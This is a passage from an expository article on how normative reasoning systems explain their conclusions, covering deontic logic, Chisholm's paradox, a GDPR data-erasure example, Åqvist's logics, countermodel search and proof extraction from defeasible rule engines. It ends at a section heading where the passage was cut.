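# Explaining what a normative reasoning system decides: proofs, arguments and how to check them

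## What does a normative reasoning system decide, and what is there to explain?

A normative reasoning system, or normative reasoner, is a computer program that takes norms and facts in a formal language and derives from them what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a typical use. The planning component of an autonomous system proposes an action, and the normative reasoner checks it against an explicit set of legal and ethical rules before the system acts. The reasoner returns a judgement on whether the action is acceptable, with an explanation. One of the paper's examples is a smart home, which must comply with data protection law because it continuously processes personal data.

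The explanation is the harder part of that output to get right. A deontic explanation ("deontic" comes from the Greek for duty) shows why something is or is not obligatory or permitted. Understanding what it must contain requires a little of the theory behind these programs.

### Norms, facts and detachment

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its usual notation writes O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and defines the other notions from that one: *p* is forbidden when not-*p* is obligatory, and permitted when not-*p* is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to Ockham. On this definition a permission is only the absence of a duty to the contrary, so an explanation of it has little to cite. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, therefore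 prefer a stronger sense, in which a permission holds only if the norms state or imply it, so an explanation can cite those norms.

Here, a fact is any statement that contains no obligation, permission or prohibition, and a norm is a rule that imposes or grants one. A traffic authority can use the sentence "You may park here for one hour" to grant a permission, and a passer-by can use it to report that the permission exists. On a common view, only the report can be true or false. Since logic studies how truth passes from premises to conclusions, there is an old worry that norms can't have a logic. One solution is to read the reasoner's output as a report that, according to these norms, something is obligatory in this situation. The explanation then covers what follows from the norms, but not whether the norms themselves are just or binding.

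Norms also come in two sorts. Regulative norms make actions obligatory, permitted or forbidden, while constitutive norms define what counts as what. Van der Torre (2022), in *Deontic Explanations*, gives the example of a park that is closed to vehicles. Cycling there is forbidden because bicycles count as vehicles (constitutive) and vehicles are forbidden in the park (regulative). An explanation that cites only the regulative norm omits the classification of bicycles as vehicles, which is the step a cyclist is most likely to dispute.

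Most norms are conditional and have the form "if *A* is the case, then *B* is obligatory". Deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional norm is called detachment, and there are two main ways to do it. Suppose every visitor to an office must sign in, and anyone who signs in must wear a badge.

- **Factual detachment** starts from what is the case. Ann has signed in, so Ann must wear a badge.
- **Deontic detachment** starts from what ought to be the case. Ann must sign in, and if she signs in she must wear a badge, so she must wear a badge. Nobody has checked whether she signed in.

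Both look harmless here, and their answers differ only when somebody breaks a rule.

### Conflicts, exceptions and broken duties

Norms can conflict in several ways, and an explanation that confuses these will mislead. In an open conflict, two duties apply and nobody can fulfil both, as when I promise one friend that I will meet Jones this afternoon and another that I won't. Sometimes one duty outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch but has to take a choking child to hospital. The lunch appointment is a real obligation, but the duty to help the child outweighs it.

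An exception works differently from a duty that arises out of a breach, and a set of holiday-cottage rules that van der Torre takes from earlier literature shows how:

1. No cottage may have a fence.
2. Any fence that is put up anyway must be white.
3. Cottages by the sea are allowed a fence.

Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has done nothing wrong, because rule 1 does not apply there. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone violates another obligation. An inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1, and must still pay any fine for the fence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the everyday examples of paying a fine on an overdue library book and apologising to a friend you have hurt. The apology does not make it permissible to have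 hurt the friend.

Because rules have exceptions, normative reasoning is usually defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. If we know only that there is a fence, we conclude that the owner has broken rule 1, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that the cottage is by the sea. Ordinary mathematical reasoning is not defeasible, since a theorem still follows however many premises are added. Benzmüller and colleagues list defeasibility as one of two elementary requirements on any framework for legal reasoning, the other being the ability to represent both constitutive and regulative rules.

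### The erasure case

One small example brings most of these difficulties together. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, built it from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Reduced to plain words, and reordered slightly, it runs:

1. The company must process personal data lawfully.
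2. If it processes the data lawfully, it must keep them.
3. If it processes the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
4. The company processed these data unlawfully.

Sentences 1 and 3 simplify real provisions. In *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists unlawful processing as one of several grounds on which a person can have data erased without undue delay. Sentence 2 is part of an agreement that Benzmüller and Parent imagine between the company and its customer, not part of the GDPR. Sentence 4 describes the situation that has arisen.

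Most people say at once that the company should erase the data, and Ciabattoni and colleagues treat this as the answer a good logic ought to explain. But applying detachment mechanically also gives the opposite answer. Sentence 4 meets the condition of sentence 3, so by factual detachment the company must erase the data. Sentence 1 makes lawful processing obligatory, and sentence 2 says that data processed lawfully must be kept, so by deontic detachment the company must keep the data, and therefore not erase them. Two plausible inferences from four reasonable sentences have produced contradictory duties, and in some logics every other obligation then follows as well.

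The trouble has nothing to do with data protection. The example has the form of a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, about a man named Jones whose neighbours need help:

| Role | Erasure case | Chisholm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Primary duty | Process the data lawfully | Jones ought to go and help |
| Duty that goes with compliance | If lawful, keep them | If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming |
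| Contrary-to-duty obligation | If unlawful, erase them | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them |
| Fact | Processing was unlawful | Jones doesn't go |

Chisholm's four sentences seem consistent with one another, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. Any decent formal version should preserve both features. Standard deontic logic, the most studied system in the field, can't manage it. Write *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". The obvious translation is

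O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t*, ¬*g*.

The first two formulas yield O*t* and the last two yield O¬*t*. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that *p* and not-*p* are never both obligatory, so this is a contradiction. Writing the two conditionals in the same form restores consistency, but makes one of them redundant, although in English it plainly added something. If the second formula becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from ¬*g*, because a classical conditional is true whenever its condition is false. If instead the third becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*g*.

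The same clash arises in an example that involves neither timing (Jones would phone before he leaves) nor actions. *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives this variant: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs.

Logicians have mostly responded by giving up one form of detachment. Those who keep factual detachment hold that the compliance duty describes an ideal course of events and gives Jones no guidance once he is staying at home. That seems right for Jones, but much less so for a man who is going to murder his mother and who, if he does, ought to do it gently. Unrestricted factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently merely because he will kill her, even though he could still avoid doing so. Those who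 keep deontic detachment reply that nobody escapes a duty by planning to break it. They then have to explain what a conditional norm is for if the truth of its condition never lets us act on it. Many of them allow factual detachment only once the condition is true and can no longer be changed. This looks promising for the erasure case, since the unlawful processing is in the past, but it does not by itself block the inference to the duty to keep the data.

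The choice of logic determines which duties the reasoner derives, and therefore what there is to explain. A program can conclude "erase", "keep", both, or nonsense from the same norms and facts.

### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose the reasoner correctly concludes that the company must erase the data. The compliance officer asks why, which could mean at least three things.

When the officer asks *why is this obligatory?*, they want the norms and facts that produce the duty. In this case, the processing was unlawful, and unlawfully processed data must be deleted. This is the easiest of the three questions to answer, since the reasons are premises the program used.

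*Why is that not obligatory?* The officer expected a duty to keep the data and wants to know why the system didn't derive one. A derivation can't answer this directly, because a failed search for one leaves nothing to read. For logics that define meaning in terms of possible situations, Ciabattoni and colleagues recommend a countermodel, a described situation in which all the premises are true and the supposed obligation is not. They consider this often the most effective way to show that an obligation doesn't hold, and perhaps the only one. In defeasible systems there may well be an argument for the duty, and then the answer has to identify what defeats it.

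*Why this despite that?* The officer knows that the customer agreement points the other way, so repeating the erasure rule will not satisfy her. She needs to see both norms and the fact that made the difference, which is that the agreement's duty to keep the data was tied to lawful processing. Such explanations are called contrastive because they account for one thing rather than, or despite, another. They matter most where people disagree. Ruhr University Bochum's page for *Logical methods for Deontic Explanations (LoDEx)*, a joint research project with Vienna and Luxembourg, gives a typical example, which is the question of why a court should entrust a child to its father rather than its mother.

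A person can also ask what a norm is for. In van der Torre's example, a park is closed to vehicles for road safety, and telling a cyclist this is a good way to explain the norm. But the derivation from the norm doesn't depend on its purpose. A reasoner can give a norm's purpose only if somebody encoded it, which is more feasible in law than elsewhere because legislators often write purposes down.

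All of these questions concern what ought to happen. They do not cover the company's actual motive for erasing the data, such as respect for the law or fear of a fine. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) notes that ethicists often use "explanation" only for an account of why something happened and call the reasons why it was good "justification". By that usage, most deontic explanations are justifications.

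### From the derivation to the text

The program produces a derivation, which is the whole chain of steps from norms and facts to the conclusion. The explanation is a selection of those steps, and the text the officer reads expresses that selection in sentences. Errors can enter at each stage, so it is useful to distinguish the three.

An explanation has to be selective because a logically correct derivation can contain any amount of irrelevant material. Ciabattoni and colleagues illustrate this with Austrian traffic law. One norm requires lights in bad weather, another requires lights in the dark, and a third imposes a toll on federal highways. The first two imply that drivers must use their lights in bad weather or darkness. All three together imply it too, since adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion in their basic logic, but the toll is irrelevant to the duty to use lights. Their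 definition therefore accepts a set of reasons only if every reason in it is needed for the conclusion. Other designers select by relevance. In the system of *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024), the standard explanation contains the norms, the principles most relevant to the conclusion and the priorities among those principles. Users can ask for the remaining principles.

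Even when an explanation selects the right reasons, poor wording can hide them. "You must erase these data because the GDPR requires it" is true in the erasure case, but it omits the one thing the company might contest, that its processing was unlawful. An explanation can also be written without any derivation behind it. In his 2022 talk, van der Torre put Chisholm's sentences to GPT-3, a language model of the time. Given the first two, it concluded that Jones should go and tell his neighbours, and gave as the reason that this was the neighbourly thing to do. Given all four, it concluded correctly that Jones ought not to tell them, and further prompts for reasons ended in speculation about Jones's motives for staying at home. The conclusions matched what detachment would give, but the stated reasons appeared nowhere in the premises. A reader who saw only the text could not have told which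 norm supported each conclusion.

### Methods

Deontic logic became a field of its own with Georg Henrik von Wright's papers of 1951, and for most of the time since then its central question has been which obligations follow from which premises. Researchers have given much less attention to explaining why they follow in a way that answers a particular person's doubt. According to the LoDEx project, formal theories of normative reasoning have so far provided justifications rather than explanations fitted to the person who asks. The Austrian Science Fund has financed the project's Vienna branch since January 2024, with an end date of December 2026, so much of the work on the subject is recent.

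The methods now available start from different ideas of what a reason is:

- Some look for a minimal set of norms and facts from which the obligation follows, as Ciabattoni and colleagues do.
- Rule engines, which apply if-then rules mechanically, can record the rules they used and return the record as a proof.
- Formal argumentation builds arguments for and against an obligation, draws a graph of which argument attacks which, and computes the sets that can stand together.
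- Dialogue models spread the same material over questions and replies, so that the person asking can challenge one reason at a time.
- Where the norms leave a conflict open, further methods bring in priorities, values or preferences and cite them among the reasons.
- For an agent that acts over time, a trace can connect each choice to the norms in force when the agent made it.
- Proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs and the machine checks every step, can certify a derivation or help to find a countermodel.
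- In the newest family, which includes *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a language model drafts the explanation and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows from it.

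## Which norms and facts make an obligation hold?

The most direct way to explain why something is obligatory is to give a short list of norms and facts from which the obligation follows. What follows depends on the logic, so Ciabattoni and colleagues begin by choosing Lennart Åqvist's systems E, F and G, which were first introduced to deal with contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Ranking possible worlds

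A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, as far as the vocabulary reaches. The erasure case needs two yes-or-no questions: did the company process the data lawfully, and does it erase them? That gives four worlds. A preference relation then compares the worlds in pairs, recording which is at least as good as which. This ranking fits all three norms of the case:

| Rank | Processing | Data |
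|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Lawful | Kept |
| 2 | Lawful | Erased |
| 3 | Unlawful | Erased |
| 4 (worst) | Unlawful | Kept |

In Åqvist's systems, the conditional obligation O(*B*/*A*) means that *B* is obligatory given *A*. It is true when *B* holds in all the best *A*-worlds. To check this, we set aside every world where *A* is false and find the remaining worlds that no other is better than. If the processing is unlawful, the worlds ranked 3 and 4 remain. The company erases the data in the better one, so the erasure rule is true. For an unconditional obligation, we consider every world. The best is rank 1, so the company ought to process lawfully and ought to keep the data.

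The three systems place different conditions on the ranking, and E places almost none. Its worlds can even be ranked in a circle, each better than the next, so that none is best. Any claim about "all the best worlds" is then trivially true, so everything is obligatory. F rules this out by requiring a best *A*-world whenever *A* is possible (limitedness). As a result, a possible condition never makes both *B* and not-*B* obligatory in F. G also requires that any two worlds be comparable and that betterness be transitive (if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third). The worlds then fall into layers, as they do in the table, so the table is a legitimate model in all three systems.

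### Minimal and complete explanations

Call the norms and facts available to the reasoner its knowledge base. A selection from the knowledge base is a minimal deontic explanation of a conclusion if it meets two conditions:

1. The conclusion follows from the selection.
2. No other selection from the knowledge base both follows from this one and suffices for the conclusion.

The second condition removes unneeded premises, such as the highway toll in the headlights example, and premises that are stronger than necessary. If the knowledge base contains both "it is raining and dark" and "it is raining", and the obligation depends only on the rain, the explanation has to use the weaker sentence.

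Taken literally, though, the condition excludes too many explanations. If a statute states one rule twice in different words and the encoder enters both versions, each version follows from the other. Each therefore disqualifies the other, and no minimal explanation using that rule is left. An implementation would have to merge equivalent norms before applying the condition.

The same definition covers violations. A violation of "given *B*, *C* is obligatory" consists of that norm, the fact *B* and the fact not-*C*. For example, a driver in bad weather with the lights off violates the combined rule requiring lights in bad weather or darkness. The minimal explanation of this violation contains the bad-weather norm, the darkness norm, the weather and the unlit lights. It includes the darkness norm, even though darkness is not one of the facts, because deriving the combined rule takes both norms.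 If the question is only about the bad-weather rule, the explanation leaves out the darkness norm.

A conclusion often has several minimal explanations, and Ciabattoni and colleagues call their disjunction the complete explanation. Their example is another Austrian provision, which requires drivers in poor visibility to use low-beam headlights, front fog lights or both. The permission to use both kinds of light together is enough to explain why a driver may use low beams, and so is the permission to use low beams alone.

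Both permissions are in the knowledge base only because the encoders added them. In ordinary speech, a duty to do one thing or another usually implies a free choice between them, but Åqvist's systems do not allow that inference. The explanation therefore cites sentences that a human reader would infer from the provision but that the provision does not state.

### Two ways to go wrong in the erasure case

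If *l* stands for "the company processes the data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases the data", the norms are O*l*, O(*e*/¬*l*) and O(¬*e*/*l*). The two obvious ways to add the fact that the processing was unlawful both fail.

The first is to add ¬*l* as a plain fact. The duty to erase does not follow. Suppose the actual world is rank 4 in the table, where the company has processed the data unlawfully and still has them. All four sentences are true there. But O*e* is about the best world overall, which is still rank 1, where the company keeps the data. A breach changes which world is actual but not the ranking. Factual detachment therefore fails in all three systems. Deontic detachment still works, so the only unconditional duty about the data that follows is the duty to keep them.

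The second is to add ¬*l* as a settled fact, one that is true in every world of the model. All three systems allow detachment from settled facts, so the duty to erase now follows. The duty to keep also follows, by deontic detachment as before. In F and G the two duties contradict each other, so every other formula follows too. F and G would be inconsistent with these premises even without the rules on keeping and erasing, because both systems guarantee a best world, O*l* makes that world lawful, and the settled fact leaves no lawful worlds.

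E avoids the contradiction by allowing models with no best world, but every unconditional obligation is trivially true in those models. As a result, "The company must process data lawfully" and "it is settled that it did not" are together enough to derive the duty to erase. By the definition, they therefore explain that duty without any mention of the erasure rule, and they would explain a duty to paint the office green equally well. Ciabattoni and colleagues reject this result. It shows that a minimal explanation can give an absurd reason for a correct conclusion, even when both premises are needed to derive it.

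Some logicians defend detachment from settled facts and argue that the problem lies in the knowledge base. On their view, the duty to process lawfully lapses once the breach is settled, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so that duty should be deleted. The remaining norms then give the right answer. But deleting duties as events unfold requires a theory of how to revise a knowledge base, which Ciabattoni and colleagues leave for later work. It would also be awkward for an auditor, who wants to cite the duty that the company breached.

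### The detached obligation

Their own repair starts from an ambiguity in the sentence "*B* is obligatory". It can mean that *B* is obligatory before we know anything about the situation, which is how Åqvist's systems read it. It can mean that *B* is obligatory given every fact there is, which asks for more information than anyone has. Or it can mean that *B* is obligatory given what we currently know. The authors define a new operator for this last meaning, the detached obligation. A fact *A* detaches an obligation to do *B* when:

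1. given *A*, *B* is obligatory;
2. *A* is true;
3. *A* and *B* can be true together, so that compliance is possible;
4. *A* and not-*B* can be true together, so that violation is possible;
5. *A* could have been false.

Condition 4 is needed because the best *A*-worlds are *A*-worlds, which makes O(*A*/*A*) always true in these systems. Without this condition, we would detach a duty to process unlawfully from the fact that the company processes unlawfully. Condition 5 distinguishes the new operator from the ordinary unconditional obligation, which does not need to be detached.

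In the erasure case, the operator gives the desired result that a duty to erase can be detached from the unlawful processing. The explanation consists of the erasure rule, the fact of unlawful processing and three statements of possibility: the processing could have been lawful, the company can erase the unlawfully processed data, and it can fail to erase them. The duty to keep the data still follows from the other two norms, but it is an ought of the other kind, so the two duties do not contradict each other.

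Strictly, this explanation is minimal only in E. F and G guarantee a best world among those with unlawful processing, and the erasure rule requires that the company erases the data in that world. The possibility of erasing therefore follows from the other premises and should be left out. The error is small, and a text for the compliance officer would probably omit all three possibilities anyway.

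A harder test is the man who is going to murder his mother and who, if he does, ought to do it gently. All five conditions hold, so he has a detached obligation to kill her gently. He does not acquire a duty to kill her, which would be the worst consequence, because he cannot violate that duty given that he kills her, so condition 4 fails. But the original complaint about factual detachment stands, because the definition requires the obligation's condition to be true regardless of whether the agent can still prevent it.

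The paper mentions marking facts that can no longer change as settled, as a possible use of the settledness operator. But past unlawful processing is such a fact, and if the encoder marks it as settled, condition 5 fails and the duty to erase disappears. The repair works only if the encoder knows to enter an irreversible event as a plain fact, which may be the right choice.

### Deciding what to do now

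The compliance officer now has two oughts, one to keep the data and one to erase them, and still has to decide. Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish judging from deliberating. A judge looks back and asks whether the company did wrong. Someone who deliberates takes the facts as given and asks what to do next. For the second purpose they define a deliberative obligation, relative to a context of norms and facts. An action is deliberatively obligatory if

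- the context leaves open whether it happens,
- there is an unconditional or detached obligation to perform it, and
- no permission to the contrary applies that rests on a more specific condition.

If the context contains no facts about the processing, the company ought to process the data lawfully and keep it. Once the context includes the unlawful processing, only the duty to erase holds, because lawful processing is no longer possible and the permission to erase defeats the general duty to keep the data. F and G derive that permission from the duty to erase, but E does not, so an encoder who uses E has to add it by hand.

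The same method handles exceptions. In simplified form, Austrian law bans motor vehicles longer than 12 metres but allows up to 500 millimetres more if aerodynamic devices cause the excess. If a 12.3-metre lorry has such a device, the more specific permission overrides the ban, and the explanation cites the permission, the length and the device. Without the device, the ban applies. For an 11-metre lorry, which any driver would consider permitted, the account yields neither a prohibition nor a permission, because the encoded law contains no norm permitting it unless someone adds one.

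F and G give the same explanations in most of the examples. They differ over a driver in poor visibility whose low beams have failed. The general rule requires low beams or fog lights, and the law also permits fog lights alone. G, unlike F, has a principle that an obligation survives when we learn something the norms permitted, so in G the rule still applies after the low beams fail. If the driver is in a tunnel, where another norm allows only low beams, G yields a real conflict: the driver must use low beams or fog lights, must not use fog lights, and has no working low beams.

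Ciabattoni and colleagues' account has no priorities between norms, so it does not resolve conflicts when neither norm is more specific. If tax law requires the company to retain the same unlawfully processed data, for example, erasing and keeping the data are both deliberatively obligatory, and each obligation has a good explanation. The account also uses a fixed knowledge base and, unlike work on "stable" explanations, does not cover whether the reasons would still hold if new facts were added.

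### Why this duty and not that one

A contrastive explanation in this framework is a pair of facts, where fact *C* rather than fact *D* explains why someone must do *A* rather than being permitted to do *B*. The pair qualifies if *C* detaches the obligation to do *A*, *D* would bring a permission to do *B*, and *A* and *B* are incompatible. *D* must also either not follow from the knowledge base or be more general than *C*. The definition also covers why someone is permitted to do *A* rather than obliged to do *B*, but not a contrast between two permissions.

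In the erasure case, it gives the officer the explanation she wanted, that the company must erase the data rather than being allowed to keep them because the processing was unlawful rather than lawful. In the lorry case, the driver may drive because of the overlong length together with the small excess and the device, rather than the overlong length alone. Here *D*, the overlong length, is also true, but it is less specific.

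The most ambitious example comes from a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Germany charged all motorway users a toll and gave owners of cars registered in Germany tax relief of the same amount. Austria objected that this favoured Germans, though neither rule mentions nationality. The authors encode four sentences:

1. Motorway users must pay the toll.
2. Users with a car registered in Germany may refrain from paying.
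3. Most people with a car registered in Germany are German.
4. Most people without one are not.

Since "most" is not a deontic notion, the last two count as facts. The paper handles them with an existing extension of Åqvist's systems, in which a second ranking orders worlds by how normal they are. An obligation to pay now holds when the most normal worlds in which the person pays are strictly better than the most normal ones in which the person doesn't. A normal non-German user has a car registered abroad, so not paying breaks rule 1. A normal German user has a car registered in Germany, so not paying is no worse than paying. So non-German users must pay and German users need not, and whether a user is German explains the difference. The court called this indirect discrimination.

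Being German does not imply having a car registered in Germany, so a system that applies a rule only when the known facts imply its condition would never reach rule 2. Conclusions drawn without that implication are defeasible. If we learn that a German user's car is registered in Austria, the obligation to pay applies again.

The evidence for all of this is a handful of simplified legal examples. The paper lists three tasks for future work: wider testing, studying the logical properties of the new operators, and comparing the results with other deontic logics.

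### Showing that something is not obligatory

The officer may still think that the company must keep the data even though it processed them unlawfully, because the customer agreement is binding. A countermodel with two worlds is enough to show that her conclusion does not follow. In the better world, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. In the worse world, which is the actual one, it processes them unlawfully and erases them.

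She can check this by hand. The best world overall is lawful, and in it the company keeps the data. In the best unlawful world, the company erases them. The actual processing was unlawful. All four sentences of the erasure case are therefore true in this model, but "given unlawful processing, the company must keep the data" is false, so the premises cannot imply it. Ciabattoni and colleagues see such models as an advantage over argumentation-based methods, which in their view lack a comparable semantics. However, a countermodel proves only that the duty doesn't follow, and doesn't identify the norm that would have been needed to derive it.

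When a computer search finds no countermodel, it might have stopped too early, because models can have any number of worlds, even infinitely many. *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024) solves this problem by showing how to turn any countermodel into a small one. The method picks out a limited number of the model's worlds, copies some of them and arranges them in a new order, so that the result still refutes the same formula. The number of worlds in the new model grows at most with the square of the formula's length, so if no countermodel exists up to that size, none exists at all. The result covers E, F, G and a fourth system between F and G. It also shows that testing validity in these logics belongs to the same complexity class as testing it in ordinary propositional logic, which had been an open question for F.

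A finite bound allows a translation into propositional logic. For each pair of worlds, a true-or-false variable represents "world *i* is at least as good as world *j*". Other variables represent whether each part of the formula is true in each world. "Given *A*, *B* is obligatory" becomes the condition that, for every world, *B* is true there, *A* is false there, or *A* is true in some strictly better world. A SAT solver can then search for truth values that satisfy the resulting propositional formula. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) takes a similar approach to a rival family of logics, in which conditional norms have no truth value.

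Köll (2025) turned Rozplokhas's translation into a working tool in *SMT-Based Automated Reasoning for Åqvist’s Deontic Logics*. Köll, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2026) followed with a conference paper, *SMT-Based Deontic Reasoning for Åqvist Logics*. The tool uses Microsoft's Z3, an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to handle other kinds of constraint, such as arithmetic. It first looks for a countermodel of the maximum size. If there is none, the formula is valid. Otherwise, it starts again with one world and adds worlds until it finds the smallest countermodel. It draws models of up to three worlds as a graph with arrows and shows larger ones as a table and in text.

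Köll used the tool to check whether Chisholm's four sentences can be true together in E. It returned the two-world model above, in which Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the better world and does neither in the worse one. Köll presents Jones's staying at home as a settled fact, but in this model it is only a plain fact, because Jones goes in the better world.

The tool is fast on small inputs. After simplifying the formulas, it took an average of 28 milliseconds per formula on a generated set of 10,460. Köll reports a speed-up of up to 25 times over countermodel search in the proof assistant Isabelle, but that figure comes from a single invalid formula, which took 338 milliseconds instead of 8,559. The generated formulas nest operators at most two deep, so these timings are weak evidence of how fast the tool would be on an encoded statute.

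Whether a countermodel exists can depend on the system. Köll tested three judgements from the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle about populations. The first is that a small population with excellent lives (A) is better than a larger one with merely good lives (B). The second is that adding people whose lives are worth living to A, which gives A+, does not make things worse. The third is that B, which is as large as A+ but more equal and slightly better off on average, is better than A+. In E, the tool found a model that satisfies all three, with three worlds in a cycle, each better than the next. In G, where betterness is transitive, it reported that no such model exists. Readers who are told whether a countermodel exists therefore need to know which system was used.

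The tool does not yet compute deontic explanations, which Köll lists as future work. It can already check validity, which is the operation needed to test whether some premises imply a conclusion. But a naive search for minimal explanations would run that check on every subset of the knowledge base, and each added norm or fact doubles the number of subsets.

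## How is a proof extracted from a rule engine?

A rule engine applies if-then rules to the facts until nothing new follows. The rules that led to a conclusion are the natural candidates for its explanation, so the engine doesn't have to try out subsets of the knowledge base. But when rules have exceptions, a conclusion also depends on the failure of every rule against it, and a proof has to account for those failures too.

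### Rules with exceptions

Defeasible logic handles such rules, and defeasible deontic logic extends it to obligations and permissions. A theory in either logic consists of facts, which nobody disputes, rules, and a superiority relation between rules. Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues (2023), in *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, give an example of each kind of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. All computer scientists are human.
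- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer scientists travel to a conference that has accepted their paper.
- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. During a pandemic, travel might be prohibited, so we no longer conclude that the computer scientists travel, but we don't conclude that they stay at home either.

The superiority relation records which rule in each listed pair prevails when their conclusions conflict. The relation is not transitive, so if rule A prevails over B and B over C, the engine does not infer that A prevails over C. An encoder who wants A to prevail over C has to list that pair too.

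The deontic version also sorts rules by what they produce. Constitutive rules produce plain statements, obligation rules produce duties, and permission rules produce explicit permissions. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022) adds a connective for contrary-to-duty obligations. The expression *a* ⊗ *b* means that *a* is obligatory and that, if someone violates this duty, *b* becomes obligatory as compensation. In the paper's example, a single rule with ⊗ expresses both the ban on engaging in credit activities without a licence and the civil penalty for violating it.

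### What counts as a proof

If the facts and strict rules already prove a statement *q*, it needs no further support. Otherwise a defeasible proof of *q* has to meet three conditions:

1. The facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite of *q*.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule for *q* is applicable, meaning that the engine has proved all of the rule's conditions.
3. Every rule for the opposite fails, defeaters included. A rule fails if the engine has refuted one of its conditions, in which case the engine discards it, or if some applicable rule for *q* is superior to it and so beats it.

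The rule that beats an opponent in condition 3 does not have to be the rule that satisfied condition 2. Pasetto and colleagues imagine a taxonomist who sees a platypus for the first time. Its milk, fur and warm blood usually indicate a mammal, but its eggs, venomous spurs and duck-like bill usually indicate something else. The taxonomist ranks milk above eggs, fur above spurs and warm blood above the bill. No single mammalian trait outranks all three objections, but each objection is outranked by one of the traits, so the taxonomist classifies the platypus as a mammal. An explanation that cited only the milk would not answer the objections based on the spurs and the bill.

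Here, "refuted" means that the engine has shown that every possible proof of the statement fails. If a statement is not among the facts and no rule concludes it, it has no possible proof, so the engine refutes it at once. Leaving out a fact therefore affects a rule that depends on it in the same way as entering the fact's opposite.

The condition for obligations has the same structure. An obligation rule for *q* must apply, and every rule that requires or permits the opposite must fail. An applicable permission that no rule beats is therefore enough to block the obligation. When two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior, the engine derives neither conclusion, whereas in Åqvist's systems F and G, everything followed from contradictory obligations.

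### From a finished computation back to a proof

A rule engine does not necessarily return a proof. SPINdle, a widely used engine from 2009, outputs a list of tagged statements. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains that each tag records whether the statement is provable, and whether as a fact or as an obligation. SPINdle can compute the whole list in time proportional to the size of the theory, but the tags do not show why a statement is or is not provable.

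*Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer engine that works in a similar way. Houdini starts from the facts and removes each proved statement from the conditions of every rule. A rule with no conditions left becomes active. For each undecided statement, the engine then compares the active rules for it with the rules against it and, if it can, marks the statement as proved or refuted. It repeats these steps until a full pass changes nothing. Its designers tested it against SPINdle on 500 randomly generated theories of 1,000 to 10,000 rules, and average times, including loading, were roughly a second at most. The first version handled only plain statements, but later versions also accept obligations, permissions and numerical conditions.

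This procedure is fast because it computes all the conclusions at once, but that also means it produces no separate proof for each one. Houdini activates every rule it can, even when the rule's conclusion already has support. The result is one large graph in which several rules may lead to the same statement and chains of rules can form cycles. Someone who asks about a single duty would have to search through the dependencies among all the conclusions.

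Pasetto and colleagues solve this by recording a depth for each statement when the engine first derives it. Facts have depth 0, and a derived statement is one level deeper than the deepest condition of the rule that produced it. To explain a conclusion, the program walks backwards along the rules, moving only to statements of smaller depth, until it reaches facts. Because the depth falls with every step, the walk cannot loop. The program can present the result as a tree, which repeats a premise wherever a rule uses it, or as a graph, which shows each premise once.

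With *n* statements and *m* rules, the number of extraction steps grows at most in proportion to *n*² · *m*. Testing every subset of the premises would take far more steps, but extraction has a less demanding goal, which is a proof of minimal depth, whose longest chain is as short as possible. In the platypus example, fur and warm blood together imply that the animal can regulate its temperature. This is another mammalian trait, and it outranks both venom and the bill, but the extracted proof leaves it out because deriving it takes an extra step. A proof of minimal depth can still contain an unnecessary rule, because the definition allows the program to use two rules against two opposing rules even when one would be enough. Minimal explanations, as Ciabattoni and colleagues define them, exclude such redundancy.

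The paper omits the proof of minimality for lack of space. As defined, the recorded depths count only the conditions of the rule that derives a statement, so the backward walk can miss the rule that beats an opponent if that rule depends on a longer chain. An implementation should count the conditions of both rules.

The proof's omissions matter more to a reader. Pasetto and colleagues decided to show the chains that support the conclusion, including the rules needed to defeat opposing rules, but not the chains behind those opposing rules. The tree for the platypus has branches for milk, fur and warm blood but none for eggs, spurs or the bill, so a reader can't tell why one trait would not have been enough. The proof also omits every rule that the engine discarded.

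The 2023 method covers only plain statements, and its designers named obligations as the next step. LoDEx's *Publications* lists a 2026 article on obligations, *Proof extraction for explanations in defeasible deontic logic*, by Pasetto, Governatori, Buriola and Cristani in the *Journal of Logic and Computation*. For a case as small as the erasure case, combining the 2022 proof conditions for obligations with the 2023 way of drawing proofs is enough.

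### The erasure case as rules

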